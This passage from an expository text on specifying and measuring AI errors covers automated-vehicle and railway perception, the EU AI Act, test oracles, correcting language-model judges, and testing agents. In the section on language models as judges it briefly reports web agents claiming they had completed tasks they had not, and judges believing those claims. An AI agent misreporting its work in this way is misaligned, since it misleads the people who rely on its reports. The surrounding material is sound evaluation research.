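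Testers can count errors defined this way. On KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed that car in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 frames with crowded scenes. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues used the upper ends of the 99 percent confidence intervals, 6.7 and 11 percent. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach is then about 1 in 90,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each kind of scene is gives a total of about 1 in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine tenths of that total, even though the detector did slightly better on them, because the confidence interval from only 67 frames is so wide.

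Salay and colleagues cautiously assume a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart, and calculate a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for crashes of this type. At ten frames a second, that is about one crash in 126 hours of driving. The real rate may be far lower, because the calculation counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash and many would end safely. It may also be higher, because they note that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, so the misses are not independent.

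Counting hazardous patterns avoids many disputes. If labellers can't agree whether a shape on the far pavement is a pedestrian, their disagreement doesn't affect the count. But which patterns are hazardous depends on the rest of the vehicle. With a tracker that dropped cars after four missed frames, nine misses could cause the crash instead of 14, even with the same detector and outputs. The list of patterns may also be incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of situations that precede 99.4 percent of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and treating the other 0.6 percent as the remaining risk. That works only if automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers.

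A specification also needs to say how distance affects whether a missed object counts as an error. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, ask whether a carmaker expects its supplier's classifier to recognise everything within range of the laser sensor or everything above a certain size in pixels. A child takes up far fewer pixels than a lorry at the same distance, so missing the child could be an error under the first rule but not the second. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways, which Hoss and colleagues review, sets a minimum field of view and calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near its edges. It describes the scenarios in words and leaves the exact values to the technical service that runs the tests.

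Piazzoni and colleagues built a simulation that could hide a vehicle from the driving software at random, and varied both the share of time it was hidden and the average length of each gap. In one scenario, an automated car follows another towards a red light at an average speed of up to 15 metres a second. If the software loses the car ahead 20 percent of the time, the miss rate is 20 percent whether each gap lasts half a second or five seconds. A specification that sets only an average miss rate therefore permits both, although at 15 metres a second the following car travels 7.5 metres during the shorter gap and 75 metres during the longer one.

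### A requirement in logic

Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a formal language for requirements of this kind, which they call spatio-temporal perception logic. It combines logic about time with logic about regions of space, so that an engineer can write rules about objects across a whole recording and a program can check them. One of their requirements is that the system must give every new object a class within one second, and that the object must keep this class until it disappears. The part about keeping the class looks like this:

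□ ∀Id₁@x. ( C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀Id₃. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₁) = C(Id₃) ) )

The formula means that if an object in view has a class in one frame, any object with the same identifier in a later frame must have the same class. The square means "always", ∀ means "for every", C is the class (zero for an object that has none yet), and F − x is the number of frames from the earlier frame to the later one.

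Writing the rule as a formula exposes decisions that are easy to miss in the English sentence. The other part of the published formula requires that an object with no class at first have one within a second and then be present, with a class, in every remaining frame. A pedestrian who gets a class in time and then walks out of the picture violates this, although the English requirement allows objects to disappear. An engineer can fix this easily after noticing it.

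Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the formula on six KITTI frames that span a fifth of a second. The detector classed one object as a cyclist twice, then as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a pedestrian and a cyclist again, so the recording failed. The check needed no ground truth because it only compared the detector's outputs with each other, but it did need identifiers that link an object from one frame to the next. The researchers assigned these by hand and note that some objects in the data are not tracked correctly, so a wrong identifier can also cause a violation. The formula defines one kind of error exactly but does not cover others. For example, a detector that called every pedestrian a car in every frame would satisfy it.

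If the rule is too strict, the engineer can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. The engineer also has to choose this threshold, since the logic only provides a way to write it down.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing a road in poor light in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote their requirement with this crash in mind. They explain that the vehicle's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the vehicle could not predict where she was going.

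Whether a label counts as an error depends on what is being tested. A detection test counts a success in every frame where the system detected something, whatever class it assigned. A classification test counts an error whenever the class was wrong, but some classes are open to dispute. Labellers could reasonably call someone wheeling a bicycle either a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the specification accepts both, a system that keeps switching between the two makes no error in any single frame.

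That same switching is the error when the predicted path is being judged. Software that expects a cyclist to ride along the lane and a pedestrian to walk across it would change its prediction each time it reclassified the object. This fault can be seen only by comparing frames in sequence.

If errors are judged by braking, the vehicle failed because it did not avoid her, and how it classified her hardly matters. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much it matters that a car mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian if it braked in time. They have no simple answer, because a serious misclassification can also cause a dangerous response.

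The level also determines which component was at fault. Hekmatnejad and colleagues attribute the crash to a perception system that was not robust enough to assign a consistent class. Piazzoni and colleagues write that, according to the investigation, the decision making was not robust against realistic perception errors. Both descriptions fit the events. If the specification requires perception to keep classes stable, perception made the error. If it requires the planning software to cope with changing classes, planning did. If it requires neither, every component can meet its specification and the vehicle can still kill someone. Piazzoni and colleagues conclude that neither component is adequate or inadequate by itself, and that engineers have to assess the two together. Someone who starts the specification from the braking and works down to perception, as Salay and colleagues do, is less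 likely to leave this gap than someone who starts from the labels.

### Cases that no rule covers

Some inputs will fit none of the rules, however carefully the specifier works. A common answer, given by the National Academies committee, is that the training data are the specification. Hoss and colleagues report a similar view of perception systems and explain that it fits awkwardly with ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, which is based on the implicit assumption that developers specify every function.

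A training set specifies answers only for the examples it contains. A learning algorithm has to extend the pattern to other inputs, and there are many ways to do so. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) discusses how developers can train many models that are about equally accurate overall but differ on individual cases. If two such models disagree about a dark shape beside the track, their shared training data do not show which one is wrong.

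The claim also implies that the data cannot contain mistakes, because if the training set were the specification, its labels would be right by definition. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used one of their formulas to find inconsistent labels in KITTI, and calling those labels inconsistent makes sense only because the formula did not come from them. Training data are better understood as evidence of what the developers want, and a written rule can override that evidence.

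Another answer is to use people as the standard. Pai mentions *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), by Hu, Salay, Czarnecki, Chechik and others. It derives requirements for the machine from changes to an image that matter for safety but don't affect human performance. For the train, the railway could gradually add artificial fog to its test scenes and find the density at which people begin to miss the figures on the track. Any figure the detector missed in thinner fog would count as an error.

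An engineer can write such a requirement in two ways. It can require the detector to give the correct answer in the fog, or only to give the same answer as it did without the fog. The second version is cheaper to test because the images don't need labels, but a detector that misses a person both in clear air and in fog satisfies it.

Human performance helps with questions of visibility, because it turns "foggy" into a measurable limit. It helps less with questions of meaning. Labellers who disagree about what counts as "near" will probably still disagree in light fog, and the requirement doesn't settle the dispute. The limit also depends on who looks, for how long and on what screen, and on how those people rate what they miss. It may be too lenient as well, since a train is still dangerous in fog too thick for any human to see a person on the track, and a railway might want sensors that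 work there.

Larwood and colleagues take a more modest approach for systems such as image generators, for which "correct" has no clear meaning. They define accuracy as the probability that the system gives an acceptable response to an input drawn from a stated distribution. Replacing "correct" with "acceptable" makes it clear that somebody has to decide what to accept. But the definition includes no method for two judges to reach the same decision, so anyone who uses it in a specification still has to name the judges or write down their criteria.

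### Accuracy as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes accuracy a legal requirement without defining it. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout the system's life. High-risk systems include some used in education and employment, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars, trains and aircraft come under their own EU safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

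As Frohnapfel and colleagues explain, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider states that purpose in the instructions for use, and so writes part of the standard it has to meet. A narrow purpose makes the duty lighter, much as a narrow operational design domain does, but providers remain responsible for conditions of use they could reasonably foresee. The Act refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies to consider more than the share of correct outputs.

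Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act also requires providers to report performance for specific persons, and that an overall figure can leave out much of this information. Suppose two models for screening job applications each judge 90 percent of 1,000 applicants correctly. If they make mistakes about different people, they disagree about 200 applicants, and the outcome for each of those applicants depends on which model the provider happened to choose. The researchers recommend training several comparable models and telling the system's users where the models conflict. This identifies unreliable outputs without requiring a rule for who deserves an interview, but it misses applicants whom all the models misjudge in the same way.

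The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European standards bodies were still working on the technical standards when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote. Systems that comply with those standards will be presumed to meet the Act. Until the standards are finished, providers have to choose their own metrics and justify the choice.

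## Deciding whether an output was an error

Calculating a failure rate from a specification such as "report anyone within one metre of the track" requires checking each output against it. The test oracles that can do this differ in cost and in the mistakes they make, and some of those mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

| Oracle | Main cost | Typical mistake | How the mistake shows |
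|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or exact rule | Writing the rule; each check is then nearly free | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form | Someone reads the rejected outputs and finds good ones |
| Second sensor | Equipment, and aligning it with the first sensor | Fails in the same conditions as the first | It doesn't, because the two sensors agree |
| One expert | Skilled time for every output | Slips, or judges a different question | A second expert gives another verdict |
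| Panel of experts | Several times as much skilled time | All misread the case in the same way | Split votes reveal doubts but not shared mistakes |
| Language model as judge | Little per output, plus human labels to check the judge | Accepts a plausible but false account | Its verdicts differ from the human labels |
| Metamorphic test | Devising the relation and running the system twice | Passes answers that are consistently wrong | It doesn't, without another oracle |

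### Checks without a human verdict

An exact rule gives wrong verdicts if it is narrower than the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a browser. It compared the automatic rules of five existing benchmarks with expert verdicts on 1,302 runs by four agents. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the right park in a full sentence. Overall, the rules recognised 55.9 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that rules that are too narrow are hard to avoid with agents, because the same request can have several acceptable responses and what is acceptable may depend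 on who asked.

Testers can check the camera's output against a second sensor instead of a rule. A laser scanner mounted beside the train's camera measures the distance and size of a shape, and darkness hardly affects it. If the two sensors disagree, someone can look at the scene. If both miss the same person, nobody has a reason to look, but testers can estimate how often this happens as long as the two sensors miss people independently. Suppose the camera finds 80 people, the scanner finds 90, and 72 of these people are found by both. The camera found 80 percent of the scanner's 90 people. If it also found 80 percent of everyone present, there were 100 people in all. The sensors found 98 between them, so both missed an estimated two people. Thick fog can make both sensors miss the same people, and the estimate is then too low.

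Metamorphic tests need no correct answer at all. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). *Gimitest* (2026) defines the relation for a program P and any two inputs *x* and *y* as

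r_i(*x*, *y*) ⇒ r_o(P(*x*), P(*y*))

A metamorphic relation specifies how a system's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a given way. For example, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) suggests that an object detector should find the same objects whether a video plays forwards or backwards. Another relation requires a detector to give the same answer with and without artificial fog. Neither test needs labelling by hand, which *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) describes as expensive.

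*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes inserting objects into laser scans of road scenes and checking that the other detections stay the same. The detected positions shift slightly, so requiring an exact match produces many false alarms, and the tester has to choose a tolerance.

A metamorphic test gives only a lower limit on the error rate, because a detector that is consistently wrong also passes. Suppose testers compare a train detector's outputs for 10,000 scenes and their mirror images. If the outputs are inconsistent for 300 pairs, at least one output in each of those pairs is wrong. That means at least 1.5 percent of the 20,000 outputs are errors, but the true rate could be far higher.

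### What people judge when they rate a detector

People are the usual oracle for images, but they do not always answer the question they are asked. Müller ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants, all laypeople. They saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Müller designed the highlights by hand, without an AI, which gave her full control over the mistakes. An instruction video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess risks, such as whether someone might step onto the tracks. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, for each image and then for the whole sequence, and explained their ratings in writing.

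The table gives the mean ratings for whole sequences. A miss is "hard" if the person was small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The train's path is the area where a passing train would hit someone.

| What the AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Hard miss | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Miss of a clearly visible person | 53.9 | | |
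| False alarm | | 78.8 | |
| Hard miss and false alarm | | | 65.1 |
| Hard miss in the train's path, under 40 metres away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Hard miss outside the path, over 80 metres away | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

A person's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than anything else. Missing someone close by in the train's path lowered ratings by 40 to 46 points more than missing someone far away and outside it, though the detector had made the same error in both cases. Müller suggests that participants had replaced the assigned task of detecting people with the larger one of avoiding collisions. They were rating the hazard as well as the error. A few marked the AI down for correctly highlighting people who were clearly in no danger. Several gave it low ratings for ignoring a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks.

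The ratings did not follow the number of errors. In all three experiments, participants were more lenient when a mistake affected only two of the ten images, but they rated mistakes in three images about the same as mistakes in all ten. They also rated whole sequences lower than the average of the individual images. For misses of clearly visible people, the sequence rating was 53.9 and the image average was 69.0. A false alarm alone lowered ratings by 16.3 points in the second experiment, but adding one to a miss lowered them by only 6.4 in the third.

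Müller expects that experts would give different ratings, and thinks railway experts might put even more weight on danger. Some factors also overlapped in the 48 sequences, since people who are hard to see are often far away. The experiments collected ratings rather than pass or fail verdicts, so they do not show how often human judges misclassify an output. They do show that turning ratings into verdicts is risky, because an auditor who counted every rating below 50 as a failure would count the average hard miss close by in the train's path but not the average hard miss far outside it. It seems safer to have people mark where they see a person before they know what the detector reported, let a program compare their marks with the detector's output, and ask about danger separately.

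### How often experts disagree

Experts who know the task can still disagree about whether a run succeeded. Lù and colleagues had a second expert judge some of the runs, and the second expert agreed with the first on 89.3 percent of them.

High agreement can also be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two labellers check 10,000 outputs, each calls 100 of them errors, and only 50 of those are the same. They agree on these 50 and on the 9,850 that both accept, which is 99 percent agreement, yet each confirms only half of the errors the other found. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

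κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In this example *c* is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so kappa is only 0.49.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 language model responses as safe or unsafe, with inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.69. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters graded answers to legal questions, with a kappa of 0.88. The tasks differ, but the legal raters had the official answer and the relevant law to refer to, which probably explains some of their higher agreement.

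A panel can correct an individual expert's mistakes by majority vote. If each of three experts misjudges 10 percent of outputs, independently of the others, the majority misjudges 2.8 percent. Voting does not correct mistakes that all three share.

How researchers treat split votes also affects how accurate an automatic judge appears. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators checked 216 runs by computer-use agents and disagreed on six. The researchers left out those six, and their automatic judge matched the annotators on 202 of the other 210, or 96.2 percent. If all six disputes had been settled against the judge, the figure for all 216 runs would have been 93.5 percent.

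### Language models as judges

Expert review of every output is slow, so developers increasingly use language models as judges instead. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges against their experts. None had a precision above 70 percent, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. The judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent put the requested cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge recorded a purchase.

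These mistakes changed both the rates and the rankings. The table gives success rates for two of the agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | Language model judge | Automatic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The judge was too generous and the rules were too strict, but both ranked the agents in the opposite order to the experts.

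Those models are now old, but newer studies still find many mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that language model judges misclassified 9 to 24 percent of runs by agents operating a phone. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had used excessive resources, but did worse on whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. A more capable model is not always a better judge. In *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 recognised unsafe answers more accurately than GPT-4.

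Sometimes a test does not count a failure that its language model judge has flagged. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had not connected the judge's scores to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

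Judges can err in either direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model that checked answers from agents with memory wrongly flagged 112 safe answers and missed only 2 of 177 unsafe ones. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* was too lenient, missing 26 violations and wrongly flagging about 10 safe responses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent, which is 26 divided by all 270 responses. Correcting a failure rate requires the share of actual violations that the judge missed, which is about 13 percent.

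### How an imperfect judge distorts a rate

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *q* the share of outputs that the judge flags as failures. Let *se*, the judge's sensitivity, be the share of failures it catches, and *sp*, its specificity, the share of good outputs it passes. Flagged outputs come from two sources. Failures make up a share *p* of all outputs, and the judge catches *se* of them, which contributes *p* × *se*. Good outputs make up 1 − *p*, and the judge wrongly flags 1 − *sp* of them. Adding the two gives

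*q* = *p* × *se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *sp*)

On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law*, human raters considered 28.0 percent of the answers wrong. The judge flagged nearly all of these, 27.1 percent of all answers, so its sensitivity (*se*) is 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.968. It also flagged 10.8 percent of all answers that the raters had accepted, for example because an answer was accurate but not specific enough, so its specificity (*sp*) is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85. The observed failure rate was therefore 37.9 percent, about a third higher than the human raters' rate.

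Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that researchers call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the 1978 paper that introduced it:

*p* = (*q* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

With the legal figures, this is (0.379 − 0.15) / 0.818, which gives the true 28 percent. The correction saves work when people label a small sample to estimate *se* and *sp* and the judge labels the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs this way to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

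The judge also has to do better than guessing. If it flags good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator, *se* + *sp* − 1, is zero, and its verdicts contain no information about *p*. This is true of any check that never flags anything, for example the one on the ordering agent, because its *se* is 0 and its *sp* is 1.

The correction also assumes that *se* and *sp* are the same in the labelled sample and the full test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a judge for which *se* + *sp* − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's answers to the same biology questions. Developers who measure *se* and *sp* on one model's answers and use them to correct both models' scores can end up confidently ranking the worse model first.

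### Why rare failures need better judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected judge makes a poor system look better than it is and a good system look worse. A judge that detects 95 percent of failures (*se* = 0.95) and passes 99 percent of acceptable outputs (*sp* = 0.99) understates the failure rate when it is above about 17 percent and overstates it when it is lower. If the true failure rate is 0.0001 and the judge checks a million outputs, it will flag about 95 of the 100 failures, but also about 10,000 acceptable outputs, so the measured failure rate will be about 100 times the true one.

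| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

If one output in 10,000 is a failure and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, the observed failure rate is about 1 percent, a hundred times the true rate, and about 99 percent of the flagged outputs are good. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports a milder case from a real audit. Violations caused by an agent's memory occurred in 81 of 855 pairs of answers. The judge caught all 81 but wrongly flagged 80 other pairs, so about half of its flags were false.

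The same problem affects safety scores for agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check for violations, such as exposing personal data, and define compliance as the share of tasks without one. If that model wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe tasks, an agent that never broke a rule would score 0.99 on average, and an agent that broke a rule in one task in 10,000 would score almost the same.

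In principle the correction removes the false flags, but it needs an extremely precise value of *sp*. Suppose the judge's specificity is really 0.991 and the testers believe it is 0.990. The judge then flags 0.909 percent of outputs, and the formula gives

*p* = (0.00909 − 0.01) / 0.94 ≈ −0.001

A failure rate of minus 0.1 percent is impossible. If the specificity is really 0.989, the same formula gives plus 0.12 percent, nearly 12 times the true rate. A mistake in the specificity shifts the estimate by about the same amount, so testers have to know the specificity to within much less than 0.0001 to measure a rate of 0.0001. A mistake in the sensitivity matters far less. If the true sensitivity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate would be only about 5 percent too low.

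To estimate *p* to within 0.0001 with the judge above, people would have to label about 4.3 million good outputs just to measure *sp*. If they made no labelling mistakes, they could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 40,000 outputs and counting the failures. Common failures require far fewer labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled outputs narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points.

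The formula also applies to human experts, who are not that accurate either. When two experts give opposite verdicts on an output that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. The annotators in *LPS-Bench* disagreed on 2.8 percent of the runs. If each run had a right answer, their average error rate was at least 1.4 percent, which is 140 times the failure rate in this example.

### Reviewing the flagged cases again

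One remedy is for people to review every output the judge flagged. At 30 seconds each, the 10,094 flagged outputs would take about 84 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the full million. If the reviewers judged every case correctly, they would discard the 9,999 false flags and keep the 95 real failures. Zhang and colleagues used a similar review on the ordering agent. Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and 85 remained after other reviewers tried to refute each one.

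Running the same automatic judge again is cheaper, but it helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent from one pass to the next. Then a second pass would leave about 100 of the false flags and a third would leave one. Each pass would also miss a few real failures, reducing the number flagged from 95 to 90 to 86. But some mistakes have a lasting cause, and a judge that mistakes a reflective vest on a fence for a person will probably do so every time. If half of the false flags had causes like that, about 5,000 would remain after any number of passes, alongside fewer than 95 real failures. More review, whether by people or by a model, also can't settle a case that the specification leaves open.

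Reviewing the flagged outputs also cannot find the failures that the judge passed. With 95 confirmed failures, the failure rate is at least 95 in a million, but testers cannot tell from these failures whether the judge missed 5 others or 100. To find out, they would have to search the 989,906 outputs that it passed. Even if it had missed 100, a random sample of 10,000 of those outputs would contain only one missed failure on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

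Testers can estimate *se*, the share of real failures the judge catches, by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many the judge flags. The estimate is usable if the planted failures resemble the real ones. But testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the judge may catch a smaller share of other kinds.

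## Building a testsuite for a loosely specified task

As with planted failures, testers can choose only inputs they have thought of. No test suite can contain every input, so each case has to represent many others that nobody will run. Testers can work out which inputs a case represents if the task has an exact rule, but they have to assume this when the task is loosely specified.

### Choosing cases from a rule

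*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) builds a test suite from exact rules in manufacturers' documents. The suite tests whether language models can tell if an operation is safe for a particular development board, a small circuit board for building and trying out electronics. For example, the Arduino Due accepts a supply of 6 to 16 volts, while the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010 accepts at most 5.5, so a 9-volt supply is safe for the Due but unsafe for the MKR.

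The Due's rule divides all possible supply voltages into three ranges: below 6 volts, 6 to 16 volts, and above 16. Testers call such ranges equivalence classes, because a correct program should return the same result for every voltage in a class. Testing 3, 9 and 20 volts covers one voltage from each class.

Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a class, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most". Testers therefore add boundary values, such as 15.9, 16 and 16.1 volts. Yang and colleagues similarly use pairs of cases at 95 and 105 percent of the same upper limit, which for a limit of 16 volts would be 15.2 and 16.8 volts.

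Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together, and trying every combination soon takes too many tests. Suppose a railway describes its test scenes by four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three postures and three distances. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. If testers instead cover every pair of conditions, such as fog with dusk or dusk with lying down, 12 well-chosen scenes are enough to include all 63 pairs. This works well if most faults depend on only one or two conditions.

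### What these methods lose on the railway

The railway can use the same methods for its person detector, but they no longer support the same conclusions. "A person lying down at dusk in fog, 60 metres away" fits countless images. Testers group these images into one class, but nothing guarantees that the detector treats them alike. It may find a worker in an orange vest and miss someone in a grey coat.

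A loose specification also makes boundary cases hard to test. If the specification only requires the detector to report people "near" the track, it sets no exact limit to test on either side of. Testers can still collect scenes in which someone stands one or two metres away, but labellers disagree about these scenes. The cases that would be the most useful tests under an exact rule therefore have the least reliable labels under a vague one.

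Coverage also depends on the list of conditions. The 12 scenes cover all 63 pairs. If the railway adds clothing to the list and distinguishes five kinds, there are 65 new pairs and 128 in all. If everybody in the 12 scenes wears a dark coat, the scenes contain only 13 of the new pairs, and coverage falls from 100 percent to 59 percent (76 / 128), although the images and the detector have not changed. A high coverage figure therefore means little unless somebody can justify the list.

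Instead of listing conditions, some researchers measure coverage inside the neural network, for instance by counting the neurons that the test images activate. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors but objects that they do not show whether the results are valid for the intended use. For example, a testsuite could activate every neuron without including an image of a person lying on the track.

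### Catalogues, probabilities and known weaknesses

Engineers commonly replace equivalence classes with a catalogue of scenarios. They often organise it as an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain, with their properties and relations. Wiesbrock's example for automatic trains includes tracks, signals, weather, road crossings and people. A catalogue makes omissions easier to notice, because readers can check whether it has an entry for someone lying between the rails. Its users assume that it contains everything important and that two scenes with the same entry are interchangeable.

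A program can search the catalogue for missing combinations, but some of its suggestions will be useless. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) give the example of a sunny scene with both snow and a rainbow. They advise filtering suggestions by how likely the scene is and how hard it would be to obtain.

A catalogue also does not show how often each scene occurs. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. Both could correct for the mix by weighting their results by how often each animal appears in service.

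Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the ontology. The modeller states how common each condition is overall and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can then draw scenes at random from the model.

The dependencies between conditions can matter as much as their frequencies. Suppose that 10 percent of the people a train encounters are in fog and 30 percent are in the dark, and that the detector misses half of those in dark fog but only 2 percent of everyone else. If fog and darkness are independent, 3 percent of people are in dark fog, and the overall miss rate is 3.4 percent. If fog occurs only in the dark, 10 percent are in dark fog, and the miss rate is 6.8 percent. The model gives the right rate only if both the frequencies and the dependencies match the railway. Weather records can supply some of this information.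 It is much harder to find out how often people lie on the track, or in what clothes.

In defect-based testing, testers look for cases that the system is likely to get wrong, rather than a typical sample. Sahu and Carlan start with an existing suite and choose a measure of data quality that relates to a known kind of defect, such as gaps in scenario coverage or sensitivity to noise. If the suite falls short on that measure, testers add cases. They then check whether the component does worse on the new cases than on the old ones, and keep those that expose weaknesses. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway track in images. Both components scored lower after the additions, as intended.

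The method depends on testers knowing which kinds of defect to look for. It also depends on lower scores revealing faults in the component, but wrong labels lower the score too. If labellers marked a bush as a person and the detector correctly ignored it, the suite records a miss, and the scene appears to be a good test. A search for difficult cases will therefore collect disputed and mislabelled cases along with those that reveal real weaknesses, unless somebody checks each addition.

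Testers also cannot use the resulting suite to estimate the failure rate in service. In the earlier hypothetical test, the detector missed 20 of 100 scenes with people. If testers add 100 scenes chosen for difficulty and the detector misses 60 of them, the pooled miss rate is 80 / 200, or 40 percent. That rate describes neither ordinary operation nor the difficult scenes, so it is better to report the two sets separately.

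### Systems that choose their own next step

Test cases are even harder to choose for agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, finds eight assumptions behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight.

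| What testers usually assume | What weakens the assumption for an agent |
|---|---|
| They can describe the possible behaviour and divide it into classes | The behaviour to judge is a whole sequence of actions |
| They know which inputs the system will receive | The agent decides what to look up while it works |
| The connected tools and services stay the same | The agent can gain tools or helper agents after the test |
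| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | A small difference at an early step changes the later ones |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent divides its goal into smaller ones and may revise them |
| Parts behave the same together as they did alone | Some behaviour appears only in the combination |
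| A human supervisor can intervene | Fast and opaque work leaves less time and understanding |

An agent that picks one of five tools at each step has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences after ten steps. Similar requests can also lead to actions with very different consequences. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes to move a maintenance unit, and also to move the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Both actions reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in one class and try only the harmless one.

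Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these problems from the properties of agents and of the methods, without testing the inferences, and that most of the literature predates agents. Some of the problems differ only in degree from those of ordinary software. A web browser receives inputs that nobody listed in advance, and a change to a database can alter what a program does without a new version. Testers have coped with both, mainly by limiting what they claim. Richard and colleagues recommend much the same for agents: limiting the agent's mission, setting rules for its actions that a program can enforce, measuring the variation between runs, and giving test results an expiry date.

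### What audits of coding benchmarks found

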